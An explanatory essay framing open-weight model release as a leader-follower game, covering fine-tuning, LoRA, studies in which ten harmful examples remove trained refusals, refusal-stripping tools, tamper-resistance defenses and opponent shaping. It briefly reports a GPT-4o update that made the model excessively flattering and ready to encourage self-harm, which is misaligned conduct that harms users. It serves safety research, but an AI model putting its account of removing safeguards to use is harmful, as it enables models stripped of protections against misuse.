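# Releasing model weights as a game against those who fine-tune them

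## What happens to a model after its weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it, but people who download it can undo that training, on purpose or by accident. A release is therefore like a game in which the developer moves first and only once. Everyone who modifies the model moves afterwards and can take their time studying the developer's move. How much a developer gains by planning for those later moves depends partly on game theory and partly on how neural networks learn.

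### Weights, loss and gradient steps

"Open" releases often leave out the training data and parts of the code, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses the term "open weights" instead of "open source". People can still change the model without the missing parts, because the weights determine its behavior and anyone who has them can continue training where the developer stopped.

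A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Training it takes a measure of how far its probabilities are from the wanted ones, and this measure is the loss. For prompts $x_i$ with wanted answers $a_i$, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid x_i; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. An answer to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. An answer with probability 1/100 adds about 4.6.

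The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the slope of the loss in that weight. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The gradient describes the slope only at the current point, so a step that is too long can increase the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The formula above is gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. Adam, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and uses them to scale that weight's steps.

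All training examples pull on the same weights. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, write out what follows from this. After one step on an example $z$, the loss on some other example $u$ changes by roughly

$$-\eta \, \nabla \ell(u;\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and training on $z$ also improves the model on $u$. If they point against each other, learning $z$ makes the model worse at $u$. A lesson in arithmetic can in this way weaken a refusal, although the training data contained nothing about refusing.

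Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new data, by these same steps. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and it takes much more memory than running the model, because the computer must hold a gradient and the optimizer's averages for each weight as well as the weight itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

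$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is very small. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size that occurs in OpenAI's GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with $r = 2$ adjusts 49,152. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the released model. Afterwards the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$ to get an ordinary model that runs no slower. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and the file holding the adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

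*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found in experiments on Llama and Qwen models that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind only when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, whereas LoRA takes only slightly more than running it, so nearly anyone who can run a released model can also retrain it.

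### What a safeguard is, and why a download is final

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from CTC at West Point, a counter-terrorism research center at the US military academy, defines a closed model as one that people reach only through the developer's interface, where the developer can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who uses it for what. Much of the safety work on closed models happens at this interface, in filters that screen requests and answers. A developer can publish filters together with open weights, but a user who holds the model can trivially switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, so a safeguard meant to keep working after the download has to be in the weights.

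One such safeguard is trained refusal. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples or human preferences until it declines harmful requests. Researchers test this by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests and having a second model judge the answers. The share of unsafe answers is the attack success rate, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) takes it to be about zero, by design, in a model fresh from its safety training. The other safeguard is removed knowledge. The developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data or tries to remove the knowledge with later training, which researchers call unlearning. A model that merely refuses still has the dangerous ability, so a follower only has to train it to stop refusing. A model that never learned the subject has to be taught it, which should take more data and more training, though Casper and colleagues note that such a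 model can still use a textbook placed in its prompt.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Casper and colleagues contrast OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month, with its closed model GPT-4o. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it excessively flattering and ready to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. Licenses do little to control released models. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, licenses tend to become more permissive from parent model to derivative, sometimes in conflict with the original terms. Open-weight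 models are also close to the most capable available; the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

### Benign, careless and adversarial followers

In game theory terms, the developer is the leader, who commits to a move first, and the many people who modify the released model are followers, who see that move and respond. Laufer and colleagues traced family trees through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one mid-sized tree, a language model by IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, and that 7% of downloads go to models that have been modified two or more times. Followers often start from a model that another follower has already modified, so a safeguard may have to survive several rounds of training by people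 who know nothing of each other.

A benign follower adapts the model for a harmless purpose, such as answering customers or solving school mathematics, without weakening the safeguards. A careless follower has the same harmless purpose but weakens the safeguards by accident. An adversarial follower wants the harmful behavior that the developer tried to prevent. The first two differ only in outcome, and a person may not know which they are until someone tests the fine-tuned model.

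In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how harmful a model's answers are after careless or adversarial followers fine-tune it. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. After each fine-tuning, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst score.

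| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (harmless instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

Fine-tuning on the ten examples took five gradient steps on Llama-2 and cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the models to refuse. The fine-tuned models also complied with harmful instructions quite unlike those in the ten examples. This fits Qi and colleagues' explanation that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

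The accidental damage is smaller and much less consistent. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-2 model on the full Alpaca data, its average harmfulness score rose from 1.05 to 1.79 on the five-point scale. Guan and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, and its score rose only from 1.18 to 1.38. Training on a random hundred of the harmless examples had no visible effect. Training settings probably explain part of the difference, since Qi and colleagues found more damage when they departed from the officially recommended settings. Newer models are still affected. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. The fine-tuned models published with *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing such damage, also refuse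 less often than the models they came from.

Researchers still debate why harmless data does this. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may simply forget earlier training, or that being helpful and being harmless may pull the weights in opposing directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* locates the damage in a mechanism on the output side of the network that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. If so, fine-tuning disturbs the steering, which would explain why refusals are easy both to break and to restore. When Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 after training fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service can require its customers to use such a mixture, but the publisher of open weights can only recommend it to whoever fine-tunes the model.

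Adversarial followers are a small minority, but one capable follower can supply everyone else who wants a model without safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. These are a small fraction of the repository, but other people repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, in formats that run on consumer hardware, and the copies stay available when the original is taken down. Most people who want such a model therefore never need to fine-tune one themselves. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications built on these models and classed a quarter of them as plainly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, so the total should not be read as a count of misuse.

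### One move against many

Unlike defenders in most areas of computer security, a developer who releases model weights cannot respond to an attack. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes this asymmetry. The developer chooses a defense and publishes the weights, and the adversarial follower examines them before choosing the data, loss, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. The attack budget is the steps, data and compute the follower spends. Because the follower sets this budget last, the developer cannot win by having trained for longer.

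The follower's one constraint is that the resulting model has to be useful. Zloczower and colleagues express this with two losses. Harmful loss is the model's average loss on answers that fulfill harmful requests, and capability loss is its average loss on tasks that measure general ability. An adversarial follower needs low harmful loss without a rise in capability loss. A developer can therefore try to keep harmful loss high under further training, or try to make capability collapse when harmful loss falls.

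Neither approach has worked reliably so far. Zloczower and colleagues applied six published defenses to four open-weight models and ran the same harmful training for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, although in a few harmfulness stayed low or general ability dropped. They varied only the length of the attack, whereas a real attacker could also change its data and objective. Tamper resistance is the amount of modification a safeguard withstands, and Casper and colleagues put the best level confirmed by independent testers at several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

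A model's refusal rate at release is weak evidence of how it will behave after other people fine-tune it. Let $\theta$ be the released model and $\theta'$ the same model after fine-tuning. The developer controls $\theta$ but has to care about $\theta'$, which depends on $\theta$ because every gradient step starts from the current weights. Two models that refuse equally often at release can respond very differently to the same ten steps of training, so the choice of $\theta$ gives the developer some influence over fine-tuning done by others.

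Game theorists who study learning players use the term "opponent shaping" for when a player chooses its own behavior to steer how another player learns. For example, a shop that knows its rival copies whatever price was profitable last month can set its own prices so that the rival learns to keep prices high. The developer's case is more unusual because the follower's learning takes place inside weights that the developer trained.

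OpenAI took a first step in this direction before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company played the adversarial follower, fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level for biological risk. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. Such a test estimates $\theta'$ for one imagined follower and helps a developer decide whether to publish. Shaping would require the developer to then change $\theta$ until the simulated $\theta'$ was acceptable, a method known as look-ahead.

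## The release written as a leader and follower game

Game theorists call a game between a leader and its followers a Stackelberg game. Economists first used these games to study markets in which one firm acts before its competitors. Security agencies adopted them later, and *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) lists patrol schedules for Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and wildlife protection among their uses. If we write a model release as a Stackelberg game, we can calculate what the release is worth to the developer, at least in simple cases, and see which facts about the followers affect that value.

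### Players, moves and knowledge

The developer's possible moves are to publish some set of weights or to publish nothing. A follower's moves are plans for further training. An adversarial follower can also choose not to attack. This option matters because a developer who cannot make attacks impossible may still be able to make them not worth the effort.

The developer has to choose the weights without knowing who will download them. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a similar problem for a company that sells fine-tuning as a service. The company trains its model without access to the customer's data and without knowing what share of it is harmful, so the model has to withstand a range of shares. The attacker in that setting controls only the data, while an attacker with open weights also controls the rest of the training.

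Airport police can randomize their patrols, so an attacker who has watched for months knows the odds but not where the guards will stand today. A developer could also choose its defense at random, but it then publishes the weights, and the attacker can study them before choosing an attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much this exposure hurts the defender. It compares the defender's payoff when both sides choose at the same time with its payoff when the attacker chooses second and knows the defender's choice. Suppose a developer has two defenses, each of which stops one of two possible attacks. If the attacker has to choose blindly, a coin toss between the defenses stops half of all attacks. If the attacker can see which defense was chosen, the coin toss stops none, because the attacker always picks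 the other attack.

A developer can also choose when to release a model and who gets it first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for models that are good at finding software flaws. The leader is an AI lab, and the followers are a defender who uses the lab's model to patch flaws and an adversary who uses it to exploit them. For each release policy, the paper solves the contest between the followers and then subtracts what the lab loses by delaying release. The best policy was to give the model to the defender first. If both get it at once, the adversary has less to do, because a patch must be tested and reach users before it protects anyone. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. The paper's capability estimates came from a panel of language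 models, so the exact length of the head start is uncertain. For open weights, a head start only delays when everyone can retrain the model, so the developer still has to decide which weights to publish.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer gains 10 from releasing a model and loses 20 if an attack succeeds. Hardening the model before release reduces the developer's payoff by 3, and withholding it gives a payoff of 0. The attacker gains 10 from a model without safeguards, but removing them reduces the attacker's payoff by 2 for the plain model and 12 for the hardened one.

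| Developer's move | Attacker's profit from an attack | Attacker's reply | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | none possible | none | 0 |
| Release the plain model | 10 − 2 = 8 | attack | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Release the hardened model | 10 − 12 = −2 | no attack | 10 − 3 = 7 |

We solve the game by working backwards. For each move by the developer, we find the attacker's most profitable reply, called its best response, and then we pick the move that leaves the developer best off. In the Stackelberg equilibrium of this game, the developer hardens the model and the attacker stays away. The developer's payoff, called the Stackelberg value, is 7. The attacker could still remove the hardened model's safeguards, but would lose 2 by doing so.

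The result depends heavily on the attacker's cost of 12, which the developer has to estimate. If attacking the hardened model really costs 4, the attacker makes a profit of 6 and attacks. The developer then gets 10 − 3 − 20 = −13, which is worse than the −10 from releasing the plain model, because it spent 3 on a defense that did not work. The developer would have withheld the model if it had known the true cost. If it thinks the cost is 12 with probability $p$ and 4 otherwise, hardening gives $7p - 13(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than 65%.

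If the attack costs exactly 10, the attacker's profit is zero and both replies are best responses. The developer gets 7 if the attacker stays away and −13 if it attacks, so the value of the game depends on how the follower breaks ties. Let $x$ be the leader's move, $BR(x)$ the set of the follower's best responses to it, and $u_L$ the leader's payoff. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and in a weak one it breaks them against the leader:

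$$V_{\text{strong}} = \max_x \max_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y), \qquad V_{\text{weak}} = \max_x \min_{y \in BR(x)} u_L(x,y)$$

The strong version seems naive, since an attacker has no reason to do the developer a favor. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) gives the usual defense of it, which is that a leader can normally change its move by a tiny amount, with almost no loss to itself, so that the follower strictly prefers the reply the leader wants. In the example, the developer would make the attack cost 10.01. Bulinski and colleagues point out that this does not always work, because in security games with extra constraints the defender may have no such small change available. A developer of open weights may be in the same position, since it has only coarse control over the cost of an attack.

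Bulinski and colleagues also prove that in a finite game with randomly drawn payoffs, with probability one, the follower has only one best response if the leader's best commitment is a single move, but has another best response that hurts the leader if that commitment is a random mixture of moves. A release is a single move, so exact ties should rarely matter. Near-ties are a more practical worry. A developer who estimates the cost of an attack at 10.5 when it is 9.5 loses 20, the same as if the follower had broken a tie against it.

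### The attacker's payoff in a published defense

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) model an actual defense as a leader and follower game in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. Their attacker uses automatic tools that strip refusals from a model without training it. These tools have to locate the internal signal behind the refusals, so the defense plants a strong decoy signal in a few little-used neurons. A tool that removes the decoy leaves the refusals in place.

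The developer commits to edited weights $\theta$. The attacker sees them and chooses an attack $a$ to maximize

$$u_A(\theta,a) = A(\theta,a) - \lambda\,[\tau - U(\theta,a)]_+ - c(a)$$

$A$ is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model fulfills, $U$ is a score for its general quality, and $\tau$ is the quality that the attacker wants to keep. $[\cdot]_+$ is the shortfall if quality is below $\tau$ and zero otherwise, $\lambda$ is the weight on that shortfall, and $c(a)$ is the cost of the attack. If $\tau = 6$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and any attack has a cost of 0.1, an attack that reaches 80% compliance but lowers quality to 5 has a payoff of 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2. The attacker prefers an attack that reaches 50% compliance and keeps quality above 6, because its payoff is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

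The penalty for lost quality also affects how to read test results. ReFAT, another defense that Muhamed and colleagues tested, had a low attack success rate after the first round of an attack that adapts to the defense, partly because the model's quality score had fallen to 2.46 out of 10. An attacker with this payoff would not want such a model, but the low success rate is not evidence that the model's refusals survived.

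The developer's side of the game is

$$\min_\theta \max_{a \in BR(\theta)} \Big( A(\theta,a) + \mu\,[\tau_D - U(\theta,\varnothing)]_+ + C_D(\theta) \Big)$$

where $U(\theta,\varnothing)$ is the model's quality without any attack, $\tau_D$ is the quality that the developer wants to keep, $\mu$ is the weight on falling short of it, and $C_D$ is the cost of the defense. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the maximum selects the one that is worst for the developer, as in a weak equilibrium. $C_D$ is small here. One optimization run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for the defenses that require training.

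On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defense cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85% to 1.8%. An attacker who remeasured the signal after each round, for up to eight rounds, reached 65%, while the best trained defense limited the same attacker to 58%. In a Stackelberg game only the attacker's best response counts, so 65% is a better measure than 1.8% of how well the defense works against a patient attacker.

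Muhamed and colleagues call a defense deterrent if every attack that keeps quality at $\tau$ or above has a success rate below some threshold. This is stricter than deterrence in the worked example because it ignores the attacker's costs, so a model that an attacker could break only at a loss would not qualify. They also leave gradient-based fine-tuning out of their set of attacks, so someone who retrains the model is an unmodeled follower, meaning one whose goal, method or budget differs from what the leader assumed.

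### Followers who learn by gradient steps

A follower who fine-tunes a model replies to the developer's weights with new weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the released weights, $\theta_T$ the weights after $T$ steps of the follower's training, and $J(\theta)$ a measure of how good a model with weights $\theta$ is from the developer's point of view. The developer's problem then has two levels:

$$\max_{\theta_0} J(\theta_T) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L_F(\theta_t), \quad t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

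$L_F$ is the follower's loss, computed on the follower's data. With several followers, the developer would use an average of $J$ over them or the worst case. The released model also has to be useful, so *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) looks for the starting weights with the lowest attack success rate after fine-tuning, among those that score at least $u$ on ordinary tasks.

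Researchers first used this kind of problem to help the follower. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) looked for starting weights from which a network learns a new task in a few steps. In their setting, the leader and the follower both want training to succeed. A developer wants training to succeed for benign followers and fail for adversarial ones, but has to release the same weights to both.

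The developer also has less power than most leaders. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) describes the general two-level problem, in which the leader's choice enters the follower's loss. The leader may, for example, write the follower's training data and so determine the follower's objective. After a release, a developer decides only where the follower's training starts and has no such control over $L_F$.

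How much the starting point matters depends on what kind of follower the developer faces. Some followers run a fixed learning rule, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps whatever model they download, much as someone would who copies the settings from a tutorial. A developer who knows the rule can calculate $\theta_T$ and look for weights on which the rule works badly. A best-responding follower examines $\theta_0$ first and then picks the training plan $a$ with the highest payoff:

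$$a^* \in \arg\max_a \, u_F(\theta_0, a)$$

If the usual learning rate fails, this follower tries another. If training took no resources and could reach any weights, the best-responding follower would reach its favorite model from any starting point, and the developer's choice of $\theta_0$ would have no effect. A developer can influence such a follower only by making some models hard or impossible to reach.

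### The gradient through the follower's training

To improve $\theta_0$ with gradient steps of its own, the developer needs the gradient of $J(\theta_T)$ with respect to $\theta_0$. It can find this gradient by asking what happens to a small change $\delta$ in the weights during one step of the follower's training. The change carries over to the next weights, but it also alters the gradient that the follower computes, by $H_t \delta$. Here $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_F$ at $\theta_t$, which records how the slope changes as the weights move. After the step, the change has become

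$$\delta - \eta H_t \delta = (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Each further step multiplies the change by another such factor. A change $\delta$ in the released weights therefore shifts the final weights by

$$(I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_1)(I - \eta H_0)\,\delta$$

The resulting change in $J$ is the dot product of this shift with $\nabla J(\theta_T)$. If we move the factors over to the other side of the dot product, their order reverses, and we get

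$$\nabla_{\theta_0} J(\theta_T) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1) \cdots (I - \eta H_{T-1})\, \nabla J(\theta_T)$$

The final gradient gives the direction in which the developer wants to move the fine-tuned model, and the factors convert it into a direction for the released model. LOLA, an opponent-shaping method for players who learn at the same time, also differentiates through the other player's update.

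The full calculation takes a lot of computation for a large model. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector without forming the whole matrix, but the developer still has to store the follower's whole simulated path and work back through it. Nichol and colleagues analyze a popular shortcut, which treats the follower's steps as constants. Every factor then becomes $I$, and the developer applies the final gradient directly to the released weights. Earlier researchers had found that the shortcut did nearly as well as the full calculation on a standard test of learning to classify images from a few examples.

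That test used short training runs. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* gives a bound on the shortcut's error for longer ones. If $M$ is the largest curvature on the path and $\eta M < 1$, the error is at most

$$(1 - \eta M)^{-T} - 1$$

times the length of the true gradient. With $\eta M = 0.01$, this is 11% after 10 steps and 65% after 50. It passes 100% at about 70 steps, and from then on the bound no longer guarantees that the shortcut points in a direction that helps the developer. This is a worst case, and the real error can be much smaller. Still, adversarial followers often train for hundreds or thousands of steps, where the bound guarantees nothing unless $\eta M$ is very small.

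### How quickly the starting point loses its influence

The product of factors is easiest to understand for a model with a single weight. Let the follower's loss be the parabola

$$L_F(\theta) = \tfrac{h}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$$

with its lowest point at $\theta^*$, the follower's optimum. The slope is $h(\theta - \theta^*)$ and the curvature is $h$ everywhere. One gradient step gives

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = (1 - \eta h)(\theta_t - \theta^*)$$

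so after $T$ steps

$$\theta_T - \theta^* = (1 - \eta h)^T (\theta_0 - \theta^*)$$

The factor $(1 - \eta h)^T$ is the share of the original distance that remains. It also measures the developer's influence, because moving $\theta_0$ by one unit moves $\theta_T$ by this much. With $\eta h = 0.1$, 35% remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. To keep the follower's final model one unit away from $\theta^*$ after 50 steps, the developer would have to release a model 194 units away. Another 22 steps would then cut the remaining distance to about a tenth of a unit.

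Lower curvature slows a follower with a fixed learning rule, but a best-responding follower can cancel the effect by raising the learning rate. If the developer finds a starting region where the curvature is ten times lower, $\eta h$ falls to 0.01 and 60% of the distance remains after 50 steps. Raising the learning rate tenfold brings $\eta h$ back to 0.1 and the remaining distance back to 0.5%.

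Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, ran into the same problem when they wanted the starting point to matter. They note that its influence on the trained model shrinks and eventually vanishes as the number of steps grows. Their remedy was to change the follower's loss by adding a penalty for moving away from the start:

$$L_F(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

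With this penalty, a share $\lambda/(\lambda + h)$ of the original distance on the parabola remains however long training lasts. If $\lambda = h$, half the distance remains. A benign follower might accept the penalty to preserve the model's other abilities, but an adversarial one would leave it out.

A good starting point alone therefore loses its effect on a follower who keeps training. But the parabola is much simpler than a neural network, and some of what it leaves out could help the developer for longer.

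This setup omits uneven curvature. A real model has many weights, and its loss can be steep in one direction and almost flat in another. Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.01. The follower has to keep the learning rate below 2, because above that the steps in the steep direction overshoot by more each time. Even at a rate just below 2, each step shrinks the distance in the flat direction by only about 2%, and about 36% of it remains after 50 steps. The follower can no longer solve the problem by raising the learning rate, although an optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's steps separately, may solve part of it. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures how uneven the curvature is.

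If the curvature in some direction is zero, the factor for that direction is exactly 1, and the starting point keeps its full influence however long the follower trains. Vicol and colleagues explain that this is common in networks with more weights than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the optimum nearest to the start, so the leader's choice of $\theta_0$ determines which optimum the follower reaches. This could protect refusals against a benign follower, if data about arithmetic leaves the loss flat in the directions on which refusals depend. It offers much less protection against an adversarial follower, whose data consists of answers to harmful requests and therefore creates a slope in those directions.

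The parabola also has only one lowest point, whereas a neural network's loss has many basins, regions from which downhill steps lead to different low points. A model released in another basin might never reach the follower's preferred weights by ordinary training. This would fit one result from Zloczower and colleagues, who trained their defended models on harmful data and found that a defense called VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B-β low at every checkpoint. They did not establish why, and VAA did not do the same for their other three models. However, a follower can choose data and learning rates that lead out of a basin.

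Finally, the cost of training could matter even if the follower would eventually reach the same weights from any start. In the game that Muhamed and colleagues describe, an attacker continues only while the added success from the next round outweighs the effort and lost quality. A round of fine-tuning costs little. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars, which is about one cent per step. At that price, starting the model ten times farther from the follower's optimum in the parabola example adds 22 steps, or 22 cents. To deter someone who values the harmful model at $1,000, a defense would have to make the attack take about 100,000 steps.

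## What opponent shaping has achieved, and what carries over to a release

Most experiments on opponent shaping use small games that two learning programs play against each other many times. A program that takes its opponent's learning into account often earns much more in these games than one that ignores it. But the program keeps playing while its opponent learns, which a developer of open weights cannot do. How useful the experiments are to a developer depends on how much of the program's advantage comes from continuing to play.

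### One step of look-ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, the method on which much of the later work builds. Two players have parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the numbers that determine how they play, and expected payoffs $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A naive learner takes gradient steps that increase its own payoff and treats the other player as fixed. If player 2 is naive, its next step is

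$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

A LOLA player maximizes its payoff after this step, $V_1(\theta_1,\,\theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. Because the step depends on $\theta_1$, player 1 can change what its opponent learns by changing how it plays. For small steps, the gradient that player 1 follows is roughly

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1}_{\text{naive}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)\,\Delta\theta_2}_{\text{anticipate}} + \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2)\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1}_{\text{shape}}$$

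The anticipation term adjusts player 1's update for the parameters the opponent will have after its next step. In the shaping term, the matrix $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ gives the effect of player 1's parameters on the direction of the opponent's step, and $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ gives the directions of change in the opponent's parameters that benefit player 1. Foerster and colleagues left out the anticipation term to concentrate on shaping.

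An example from Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, makes the difference concrete. A proposer divides $10, either fairly at $5 each or unfairly, keeping $8 and offering $2. The responder always accepts a fair split. It can reject an unfair one, and then both get nothing. If $p$ is the probability of a fair offer and $q$ the probability that the responder accepts an unfair one, the payoffs are

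$$V_{\text{prop}} = 5p + 8(1-p)q, \qquad V_{\text{resp}} = 5p + 2(1-p)q$$

Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both one half, the players adjust these probabilities directly, and $\eta = 0.1$. A naive responder's payoff rises with $q$ at a rate of $2(1-p) = 1$, so it learns to accept unfair offers. The proposer's next step is $\eta(5 - 8q) = 0.1$ towards fairness. Anticipating that step lowers the responder's slope by 0.2, because unfair offers are about to become a little rarer. The shaping term is much larger. Raising $q$ reduces the proposer's step at a rate of $8\eta = 0.8$, and the responder's payoff rises with $p$ at a rate of $5 - 2q = 4$, so the shaping term is $-0.8 \times 4 = -3.2$. The total gradient is $1 - 0.2 - 3.2 = -2.4$. A LOLA responder therefore learns to reject unfair offers, which teaches the proposer to make fair ones.

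### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is always better in a single round, but in a repeated game a player can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

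The players remembered only the previous round, so five probabilities defined a strategy, with one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. After 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which means they almost always defected. Pairs of LOLA players averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive pairs. These players could calculate their gradients exactly. When LOLA players had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, their average fell to −1.17 and they played tit-for-tat 66.4% of the time.

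A LOLA player facing a naive learner is closer to a developer facing someone who runs ordinary training. The LOLA player got −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, who got −1.99 each in the same comparison.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, ran the same game with LookAhead, which keeps the anticipation term and removes the shaping term. LookAhead players mostly defected. Predicting the opponent's next step was therefore not enough to produce cooperation, and players also had to account for their influence on that step.

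### Faults in LOLA and attempts to repair them

LOLA's calculation requires the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues tested it with and without access to the parameters in a game where two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each player is assigned a color, gets 1 point for taking any coin, and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of that color. About 80% of the coins LOLA players took were their own color when they could read each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from behavior. Later methods often require the same kind of information. For example, *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) assumes access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

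Two LOLA players can also make each other worse off. Letcher and colleagues show this with an imaginary tandem whose riders face opposite directions and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Their losses are $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$, so each wants to pedal forwards but both lose if they push against each other. Naive learners can settle anywhere on the line $x+y=1$, where their average loss is zero. LOLA players with a learning rate of 0.1 end up at $x+y=4/3$ with an average loss of 4/9. Each pushes harder because it expects the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call arrogant behavior.

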